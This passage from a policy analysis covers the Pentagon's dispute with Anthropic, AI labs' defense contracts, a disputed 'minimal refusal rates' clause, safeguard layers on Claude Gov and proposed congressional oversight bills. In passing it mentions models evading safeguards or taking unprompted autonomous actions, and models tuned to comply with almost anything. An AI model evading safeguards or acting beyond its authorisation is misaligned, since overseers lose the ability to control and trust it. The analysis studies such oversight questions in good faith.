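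Henderson's reading fits the words around "manipulate" better. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" both suggest an enemy, and a neutral reading of "manipulate" would cover nearly everything a software company does to its product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. Still, the majority's practical concern was reasonable, because a system that fails in battle is just as dangerous if its maker meant well.

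The decision matters for AI safety beyond Anthropic's two limits, because every lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If a defense secretary decided that a refusal endangered national security, the lab's good reasons would not exempt the refusal from the definition. The secretary would still have to make a formal finding, and a court could review it. But the majority wrote that balancing the competing risks of AI was a job for the president and the secretary, so the court's review might not be demanding.

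The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported regulating AI. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. However, it was judging only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 act, while Lin was also judging a ban across the whole government and an order to private companies. The government itself stressed this difference in September, when it told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

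On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant the petition, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider measures.

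### Replacing Claude

In early March, before the courts had ruled, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 10, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that work on Maven, the military's main system for analyzing intelligence and finding targets, had moved entirely months earlier. Maven's users now had models from OpenAI and xAI, both of which had accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard. Michael said the users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. He had led the failed negotiations, which gave him a strong reason to say the move was going well.

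Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. Using several suppliers is sensible, since any lab can fall behind, but it weakens each lab's bargaining position. The Pentagon took about six months to replace most of what Anthropic, the sole supplier, had provided for this work. That counts against the closed-alliance argument that the government's dependence on a few labs protects those labs from punishment.

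Other officials kept working with Anthropic. In April, the company announced it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. He saw this as further evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. It also shows the limits of treating "the state" as a single actor with one plan.

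The dispute was expensive for Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it half to all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

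Yet Anthropic survived, and the government cited reports of its growing revenue in April and June as proof that it had suffered little. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her injunction was protecting the company at the time, but the designation under the 2018 act remained in force throughout. The growth suggests that a leading lab can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. It is much weaker evidence that a lab could survive Hegseth's original order, which would have applied to the large cloud companies that host its models. A smaller lab that earns more of its income from defense might not survive even the narrower exclusion.

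### How far the evidence for coercion goes

The dispute contains some support for each of the four views.

| Fact | View it favors | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth required "any lawful use" in every AI contract | Coercion | Buyers normally set terms, and a lab can decline to sell |
| Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Coercion | Lin blocked the order within a month |
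| Retired officers, judges and civil liberties groups joined the court fight | Issue network | Their briefs did not change the terms for classified work |
| Congressional committees did not ask for more information after Hegseth's letters | Closed alliance | Members may have been busy, divided or content to let the courts decide |
| OpenAI and xAI took over much of the work | Closed alliance or coercion | They may simply have had no objection to the terms |
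| Agencies worked with Anthropic on cyber defense during the dispute | Defense ties help safety | Both sides wanted the same thing in that area |

The rival labs' behavior is the hardest of these to interpret. Lin reasoned that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic to deter others. But Hegseth said on February 24, before he had punished anyone, that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, fear of a designation can't explain why they had kept quiet until then. They may have agreed with the Pentagon, wanted the business, or concluded from the January directive that arguing was pointless. OpenAI's agreement came within hours of the break with Anthropic, so fear could have contributed, as could the chance to replace a competitor.

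The dispute supports the issue-network view less than the long list of briefs suggests. Anthropic took its case to new venues, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect of a losing side. Michael complained that it had sought out a friendly court in California. The company won there, and the public learned a great deal about the terms of military AI, but the Pentagon still got its classified models without Anthropic's limits. Even if Anthropic won completely on appeal, officials could still buy from labs that asked for no limits.

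By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the Pentagon's intent is easy to establish, because Hegseth announced it. The shift in policy is also clear, at least for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whether the shift went against the public interest depends on whether elected officials had already chosen it. Trump and his appointees had, and they can claim a democratic mandate. Congress passed supply chain laws aimed at sabotage, but it is much less clear that lawmakers chose to let the executive use them against a company that openly insisted on limits.

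The dispute concerned what the military may do with a model. It is weak evidence of which dangers the government funds or tests for, unless labs and their employees have become afraid to raise some of them. In a brief to Lin, 38 people working in AI warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate. Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed openly in support of a rival, so some were still willing to speak publicly. A lab's leaders, however, could decide never to propose a limit that might anger the Pentagon. That kind of coercion would be the most effective and the hardest to prove, because there would be no ultimatum or lawsuit to cite as evidence.

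## What the contracts pay and what they require

Whether a lab's leaders would hold back in this way depends on what they stand to lose. The contract money is the easiest part of that to measure. The agreements the four labs signed in the summer of 2025 each have a ceiling of $200 million over two years, but the Pentagon can spend far less.

*HQ08832590012*, the page on OpenAI's agreement at the contract-tracking site HigherGov, lists $1,999,998 committed at the time of the award. By the end of March 2026, officials had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. The Pentagon later added products to the agreements and blacked out their descriptions before releasing the paperwork, so these figures may leave out some classified work.

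### About 0.2 percent of revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If the Pentagon spent up to the contract ceilings, the two companies would together get $200 million a year, or 0.2 percent of that total. At their July rate, they took about 11 minutes to bring in as much as the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI.

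Lockheed Martin, by contrast, made 73 percent of its $71 billion in sales in 2024 to the US government, according to its annual report.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile on a research site for investors, estimates that the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. The Pentagon contract was therefore worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue when the two began to argue during the winter negotiations, and about 0.1 percent by the fall.

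| Government money | Amount per year | Company revenue per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract ceilings for OpenAI and Anthropic | $200 million | $100 billion (July 2026) | 0.2% |
| Contract ceiling for Anthropic | $100 million | $9 billion (end of 2025) | 1.1% |
| Contract ceiling for Anthropic | $100 million | $80 billion (October 2026) | 0.1% |
| Lockheed Martin's sales to the US government | About $52 billion | $71 billion (2024) | 73% |

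Federal spending on AI has grown quickly, but established contractors get most of it. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, counted $7.2 billion in commitments to AI contracts, up from $675 million in 2024. If agencies used every option, the contracts would be worth $91.8 billion, and the Pentagon accounts for 98.9 percent of that. The largest vendors include Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC. Some contractors build their products on the labs' models, as Palantir does with Maven, so part of the money reaches the labs without appearing under their names.

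GenAI.mil suggests how large the direct business could become. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced the platform in December 2025 for more than 3 million people. Google's Gemini was the only frontier model on it until August 31, 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok joined. All three are approved to handle sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon expects people to use the military version of ChatGPT for planning, logistics and administration.

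If the Pentagon paid $20 a month, a common price for a consumer subscription, for each of the 3 million, three suppliers would share $720 million a year, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. Actual use is probably much lighter. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil didn't let people build agents or connect it to their email. Another official had ordered staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before presenting it.

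### How a small customer can have power

This would nearly settle the matter if labs depended on the Pentagon only for revenue, but sociologists have long argued that power depends on more than the size of a payment. Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) defines one party's power over another as the second party's dependence on the first. A lab depends more on the Pentagon the more it wants something the Pentagon controls, and less the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere.

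Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to organizations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), developing what became known as resource dependence theory. They argued that a resource gives its holder power over an organization if the organization needs it, the holder is free to decide who gets it, and there are few other sources. Need depends on more than the amount of money involved. A restaurant may pay little for its liquor license but could lose half its business if the city revoked it.

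The labs can easily replace the Pentagon's payments, but not some of the other things it controls, such as access to classified networks, which only the government can grant. Being first on those networks also has some value as publicity. When Amodei (2026) turned down the Pentagon's terms in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he also pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab on those networks and the first to supply custom models for national security. A bank or hospital that worries about security may be reassured that the military has vetted a supplier.

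Anonymous insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. This is a guess about a market that barely existed two years earlier, but agencies have committed less than their contracts allow, so the market has room to grow. A lab that expects large future contracts might give way now to protect them.

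The labs are most exposed through their other customers, because many large companies that do some business with the Pentagon also buy AI for unrelated work. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars from contracts with private parties were at risk in the near term. It later estimated that all of the government's measures together could cost it several billion dollars. A loss of $3 billion, for instance, would be 30 times the yearly ceiling on its Pentagon contract and about 9 percent of the $33 billion in revenue it reported for the first three quarters of 2026.

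Anthropic had a reason to make the damage look large in court and small to its customers. It told customers that the designation under the older procurement law covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that even a defense contractor could keep using it for everything else. This is compatible with its larger estimate in court, which assumed that Hegseth's order against all commercial activity would stand. But cautious customers may not study the difference. The company warned in its filing to go public that, however the courts ruled, the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

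Customers can also push a lab away from defense work. After OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent in a day and Claude downloads rose 51 percent over the weekend, according to data from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported by Quartz. A one-day jump doesn't show how many people left for good. But labs earn far more from civilians than from the Pentagon, so losing even a small share of civilian customers could cost them more than a defense contract brings in.

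Emerson's theory also applies to the Pentagon, which reduced its own dependence when it replaced Claude with models from several suppliers. An official told Vincent in August that the department wanted to avoid being locked in to any vendor.

So the labs don't need the Pentagon's money, but they do need the government not to turn against them. This gives officials influence mainly when they are willing to use the powers of the state, and it doesn't always work. Anthropic refused even though, as the main supplier, it had more to lose than any rival. Its unusually fast growth must have made refusing easier. A lab with falling revenue and a large bill for data centers might decide differently.

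### What the labs agreed to do

The contracts show that the Pentagon wanted more than software. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages covering the 2025 agreements with all four labs and some of the later changes. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes several kinds of cooperation.

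All four agreements provide for two-way information sharing. The labs brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, how other customers use them and what future models may be able to do. They also comment on the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs may receive briefings on military operations and threats, the department's AI plans, and benchmark datasets, which are sets of problems for measuring how well a model does a particular military task, such as summarizing intelligence reports.

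Military benchmarks could influence a lab's priorities without any order from the Pentagon, because engineers tend to improve what they can measure. If the Pentagon supplies a good test for analyzing satellite images, and nobody supplies one for giving sound advice to a depressed teenager, the first task may get more attention. But civilian customers and outside researchers also supply many tests. The contracts permit the Pentagon to share its datasets, but they are not evidence that a lab has trained on those datasets or dropped other work.

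The threat briefings could also influence release decisions, because one of their purposes under the contracts is to inform the "development / release of technologies". This could make the public safer, since a lab that learns from a classified briefing that a foreign group is trying to misuse models for cyberattacks might delay a release or add safeguards. It could also lead a lab to give more weight to dangers the military tracks than to those it doesn't. Outsiders could not easily tell which had happened, because the lab could not explain its reasons.

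The contracts also provide for "tabletop exercises", in which engineers and policy experts from the labs play through an imagined crisis with officials. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology. The labs would forecast the risks of upcoming models, which Khlaaf criticized as a conflict of interest. Repeatedly refining the models was supposed to help with intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

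These terms make the labs look more like the contractors Adams studied than their revenue does, because the Pentagon has asked its AI suppliers for advice on how much AI it should adopt. Officials need technical advice, and few people outside the labs know what the next models will do, so the arrangement is not necessarily improper. Showing that the labs captured the Pentagon's plans would require comparing their advice with officials' decisions and independent experts' recommendations, but the released pages don't include the advice.

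OpenAI's amended contract of February 27, 2026 also lets the company place engineers inside military organizations, including combatant commands, which run operations in particular regions. Engineers working beside users could notice when a model fails or when someone uses it for a forbidden purpose. Anthropic had no comparable way to observe its own model in use. When Bloomberg News asked whether its tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he didn't know. But embedded engineers may also come to identify with the unit they serve. Kwak's account of cultural capture gives reason to expect this, although he was writing about officials who identify with an industry rather than the reverse.

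### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The released document most relevant to safety is also the most disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, that asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed a version with that label on February 6, 2026.

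OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the department had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the final contract has no such clause.

There are some reasons for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and the document had no draft marking. When asked, the Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. An aide to the undersecretary for research and engineering suggested that the released documents had been mixed up with the signed contract.

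A clerical mistake is quite possible in a 400-page release, and OpenAI would risk a lot by lying about a document that a court could order the government to produce. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon asked for the clause, as OpenAI itself says, but that OpenAI's acceptance of it is unproven.

If OpenAI's account is right, the episode is some evidence that labs don't simply give in to whatever the Pentagon wants. OpenAI rejected a demand about how its model should behave, and the Pentagon backed down and later expanded the contract. OpenAI refused in private, weeks before the government punished Anthropic for a refusal that had become public. Labs may have more room to bargain in private. That would help them protect their safety rules, but the public would have to rely on the labs' own accounts.

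A customer can ask for fewer refusals without asking for less safety. Anthropic, for example, worked to reduce Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where researchers have to ask about dangerous germs, just as military planners have to ask about explosives. But a target for the overall refusal rate counts every refusal as a failure. A lab could meet it by teaching the model to recognize legitimate military questions, or by teaching it to comply with almost anything. A better clause would list the kinds of request the model should accept and those it should still refuse.

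### From a clause to a model's behavior

A contract affects a model only if someone turns its terms into training, settings or rules for users, and each of these has different consequences.

| Method | What the lab or the Pentagon changes | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning | The lab trains a copy of the model further, for example on military requests it should accept, which alters that copy's weights | Testers who compare the military and public copies |
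| System settings | Operators rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, or loosen the filters that screen requests and answers | Whoever runs the system |
| Usage policy | The parties change what users promise not to do, while the model stays the same | Only someone who can see how people use the model |

The order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic made for national security customers, differed from the commercial version in all three.

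On Claude Gov, the second layer was much weaker. The software gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Because the company couldn't enforce its looser usage policy either, the two limits that caused the break with the Pentagon depended almost entirely on trust. Removing them from the contract would have changed what the military was allowed to do with Claude, but not how Claude responded.

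A refusal-rate clause works differently because it sets a requirement for the product. OpenAI would have had to retrain a copy of its model or adjust its settings to comply. Such clauses are therefore better evidence of whether the Pentagon is weakening a lab's safety work than "any lawful use" terms, which have caused far more public argument.

Military versions of a model could affect the public ones, but not automatically. According to Lin's order, a deployed Claude model is static. It doesn't learn from its users, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. If a lab fine-tunes a separate copy for the Pentagon, the public version doesn't change.

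Indirect effects are more plausible. A lab usually builds its military and public versions from the same underlying model, and it might decide that one permissive base is cheaper to maintain than two different ones. It might also reuse training data prepared for the military, or move its best safety engineers onto the Pentagon's requests. The public could benefit if a lab found a flaw in the military version and corrected both. The Intercept's account of the contracts does not include a case of a lab changing its public model because the Pentagon asked. Researchers could look for one by testing successive public models on the same borderline military questions to see whether refusals fell after a contract, though a drop could also mean that the lab had reduced mistaken refusals.

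### The classified-network agreements

After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI for models on its classified networks. Its May 2026 agreements are for "lawful operational use". "Operational" means these models would help with real missions, whereas the 2025 contracts were for prototypes. The word "lawful" follows Hegseth's January directive.

OpenAI says it kept three limits. According to Evans, the company's signed agreement prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two seem very similar to the limits for which the government blacklisted Anthropic, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have kept them while accepting the Pentagon's standard.

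One possible explanation is that OpenAI's clauses forbid only what the law already forbids, in which case the Pentagon would have given up nothing and OpenAI could still truthfully call them restrictions. Another is that the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's wish to decide when they applied. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal, called its safety measures "safety theater" in an internal memo published by the news site The Information.

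The Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The section could give OpenAI real power to monitor its model, or it could describe the Pentagon's own supervision. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies have fewer safeguards, because the government had not yet handed over the paperwork for their classified deployments. Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

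Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, thinks the close working relationship casts doubt on the labs' stated limits. She said the companies kept talking about firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that listed autonomous systems among their purposes. This is a fair criticism of their public relations, but such contracts don't always conflict with those red lines. An autonomous system could be a supply truck or a drone that looks for survivors, and a lab could help with those while refusing to let its model choose whom to kill. The public can't check where a lab draws that line, which is a good reason to release the oversight sections.

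### Policies that changed before the money arrived

The labs had been loosening their rules on military use before these contracts. OpenAI's terms explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, when the company removed the ban. A year and a half later, it accepted a contract to build prototypes for fighting wars. In 2025, Google dropped a promise not to use AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

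Anthropic moved in the same direction in a different way. It first loosened its terms for military users, then offered to drop all but two of the remaining restrictions.

| Lab | Earlier position | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A ban on "military and warfare" uses, until early 2024 | Classified use, with three limits that it says are in the contract |
| Google | A promise not to build AI for weapons or certain surveillance, until 2025 | Models on GenAI.mil and an agreement for classified use |
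| Anthropic | A looser policy for military users, with bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | The same two bans, and no place in the Pentagon's supply chain |
| xAI | No comparable public reversal | Models on GenAI.mil and classified use under the Pentagon's lawful-use standard |

OpenAI and Google changed their policies before the Pentagon signed the 2025 agreements, so they were not protecting money they earned from them. They may have been preparing to compete for that money, which is consistent with resource dependence theory because an organization can adapt to a resource it hopes to get. But the labs could also have changed their minds about the military for reasons of their own, such as concern about China, or followed one another because none wanted to be the only company left out.

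A charge of capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard depends heavily on which explanation is right. If Pentagon officials told the labs in 2023 or 2024 that they would get no contracts until they dropped the bans, the officials caused at least part of the change. If the labs dropped the bans first and then offered their services, they sought the relationship themselves, as the closed-alliance view would predict. Emails or meeting notes from before the policy changes would help show which happened, but The Intercept's documents begin with the 2025 contracts.

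## Which committees write the rules

Congress could legislate much of what the labs and the Pentagon now settle by contract. If a closed alliance is forming, we would expect the Armed Services Committees to be writing the laws that matter most for AI safety, or stopping anyone else from writing them. So far, the work is divided between them and the civilian committees. The civilian committees have the more ambitious bills on how labs build and release models, but those bills have moved slowly. The defense committees control most of the limits on what the military may do with AI, and they have a bill that Congress passes every year.

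### Why other subjects end up in the defense bill

The Speaker of the House sends each new bill to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. Armed Services covers the military. Energy and Commerce covers interstate commerce, which includes nearly everything a lab sells to the public. The Science Committee oversees the standards agency that houses CAISI. A bill to regulate every frontier lab would normally go to civilian committees, while a bill on what the Pentagon may buy or do would go to Armed Services.

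AI bills get through civilian committees more easily than they get a vote in the full House. Members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

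The Senate Armed Services Committee, by contrast, describes its fiscal 2027 bill as the 66th annual NDAA. A provision inside the NDAA doesn't need separate floor time, and once the final text is settled, a member who opposes the provision has to vote against the whole defense bill to stop it. The NDAA is also appealing because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

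Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried this route in 2025. They started in a civilian committee, Energy and Commerce, which put a 10-year ban into that year's budget bill, as Axios (2025) reported in May. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and other Republican leaders tried to add similar language to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, according to StateScoop. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they had to drop the language despite President Trump's support. The Senate then passed the NDAA by 77 votes to 20, according to The Washington Times (2025).

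Party leaders wanted to use the defense bill because it was sure to pass, and there is little sign that the defense committees were trying to take over AI regulation. The episode also shows that even a president and the House leadership can't attach whatever they like to it. It is only weak evidence against a closed alliance, though, because the Pentagon had little stake in whether California or New York could regulate chatbots.

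The fiscal 2027 bill has met more opposition than usual. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House first voted down the rule for debating it. The House then passed the bill by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9, after a vote of 26 to 1 the year before. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that on July 14 a motion to begin debate in the full Senate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Cater's sugar subgovernment never faced margins this narrow. A narrow majority lets a handful of members demand changes, which gives outsiders more chances to get something into the bill or keep something out.

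### Do committee members steer the contracts?

If the triangle theory is right, spending data should show that members of the defense committees bring more military money home than other members do. In a 1972 study of House districts, Carol Goss found that committee members' districts had more jobs at military bases, but no similar advantage in jobs at private defense plants. That difference makes sense because the government decides where to put a base, while a contract usually has to go to a company that already has a factory and engineers.

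In *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), Kenneth Mayer concluded from contract records, interviews and the histories of particular weapons that politics affects contracts mostly at the margins. Members of Congress can delay a program's cancellation for a few years, and they like to announce awards as if they had won them, but they rarely decide which company wins a major competition. The military services and contractors can still benefit from the belief that members have this power, because a member who expects a vote to bring jobs home is more likely to support the program.

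*Congress and Defense Spending* (2002), by Barry Rundquist and Thomas Carsey, found more influence. It tracked the Pentagon's direct contracts with companies in each state from the 1960s to the 1990s, using statistical models that allowed for influence in both directions. States with members on the defense committees tended to get more contracts, especially when those members belonged to the majority party. But states that already had a lot of defense business were also more likely to get members onto the committees. Simply comparing committee members' states with the rest would therefore exaggerate the committees' power.

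These studies weaken the theory that committee members hand out contracts as favors, but they don't refute the milder theory that a committee protects an industry as a whole without choosing which companies win. The data also don't show where all the money goes, because they assign each contract to the place where the main contractor does the work, even if subcontractors elsewhere get much of the money.

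There is even less reason to think that local jobs explain frontier AI contracts. CDAO gave all four labs the same contract ceiling in 2025, and the labs are concentrated around San Francisco. No Armed Services Committee member needed to lobby for that result, since these were the obvious companies to ask. Data centers, which bring construction jobs and tax revenue, might eventually spread the industry across many states, as aircraft makers are now. For now, the defense committees influence AI much more through the rules they write than through the contracts they could steer.

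### Rules for the military and its suppliers

The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed in December 2025, already required the Pentagon to write security standards for its AI suppliers, covering risks such as model theft, tampering and poisoned training data. It banned Pentagon systems from using models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It also required a department-wide framework for assessing models and a steering committee to study much more advanced AI, including systems that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

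This is close to what the closed-alliance view predicts. The firmest requirements concern theft and foreign suppliers, while the response to misalignment is mostly a study. But these priorities could also reflect what was feasible. Officials know how to write a security standard, but in 2025 nobody knew how to write a good standard for judging whether a model shares its operator's aims.

The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 text goes much further. As Arms Control Today reports, it would put into law the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which until now has come from the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. The directive never clearly defined the phrase. The committee spelled out what a system would need:

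- supervision by a human operator, with enough monitoring data to make that possible
- a way to intervene or shut the system down, including manual control if something fails
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- compliance with the law of armed conflict, treaties and the rules of engagement

The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be the most useful part for safety research, since airlines learned a great deal from near misses. The committee would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

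Most of this language came from a bill by Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. The Republican majority accepted it, along with large parts of another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. In the same text, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. But it was still willing to bind the Pentagon by law on a subject where the Pentagon had previously been able to rewrite its own rules, which a closed alliance would have little reason to do.

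The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those several Democratic senators had proposed. This looks something like agenda capture, since the committee chose weaker wording than it had available and did nearly all its work in closed session. The Congressional Research Service records that six of the seven subcommittees, and then the full committee, met in closed session.

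But the weaker wording came from Reed and Coons themselves. They may have chosen it because they thought Republicans would accept it, or because the Judiciary and Intelligence Committees normally write surveillance law. Proving capture would require showing that a lab or the Pentagon asked for the change, since a committee can also weaken a proposal simply to win a majority.

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House version friendlier to industry than the Senate's, with provisions to speed up the purchase of commercial products and limit the number of contract clauses that apply to them. The senators are stricter with the Pentagon: they want more reports from it and would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set goals. Field describes both versions as attempts by Congress to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after a year of disputes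 over the war with Iran and the firing of senior officers. These checks are unexpected if the committees are the Pentagon's allies, as the theory assumes. The House's industry provisions fit the theory better, though they benefit the companies more than the Pentagon.

### A bill for the biggest AI contractors

In October 2026 two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed a more direct way to use defense purchasing to make AI safer. Their bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and any past cases when a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. At least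 every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

The reporting deadline depends on the kind of problem. A contractor would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of deciding that the problem was material. The longer deadline is reasonable because strange behavior can take time to understand. But the company makes the first judgment about whether a problem is material, so it could delay a report by taking longer to decide.

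Gillibrand justified the bill by saying the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks talked about adversaries stealing technology and exploiting weak links. They could agree on one bill because preventing model theft and catching model misbehavior both require suppliers to watch their systems closely and admit when something goes wrong. This supports the view that defense ties can help safety. Misalignment gets onto the defense agenda as a kind of insider threat, much as Scharre suggested, and the bill is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act.

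However, the reports would go to the Pentagon. Nothing in the sponsors' account suggests that the public or outside researchers would see them, or that the Pentagon would have to stop using a model after a bad report. Coverage also depends on whether officials count a contract's ceiling or the much smaller amount they have committed to spend. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI would have qualified at signing only if officials counted the ceiling. A lab that stayed out of defense work, or that the Pentagon had excluded from it, would have no duties, even if its public models were just as dangerous.

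### Rules for every frontier lab

The main civilian proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took it from a broader draft they released in June, which a safety group criticized at the time for doing too little about advanced AI, Roll Call reported. The new bill would set up audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). On July 23, the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, but not to Armed Services (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

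The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more duties on larger developers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed it. "Very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion, would also need an assessment at least every six months of whether their safety measures were good enough.

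Private organizations licensed by Commerce would carry out these assessments. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after the developer's precautions. Khlaaf and West criticized labs for setting their own risk thresholds, and here Congress would at least write one down. But the threshold is very loose and has no number attached, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The developer would also hire its own assessor, which could give industry influence over the results. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and by requiring assessors to send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.

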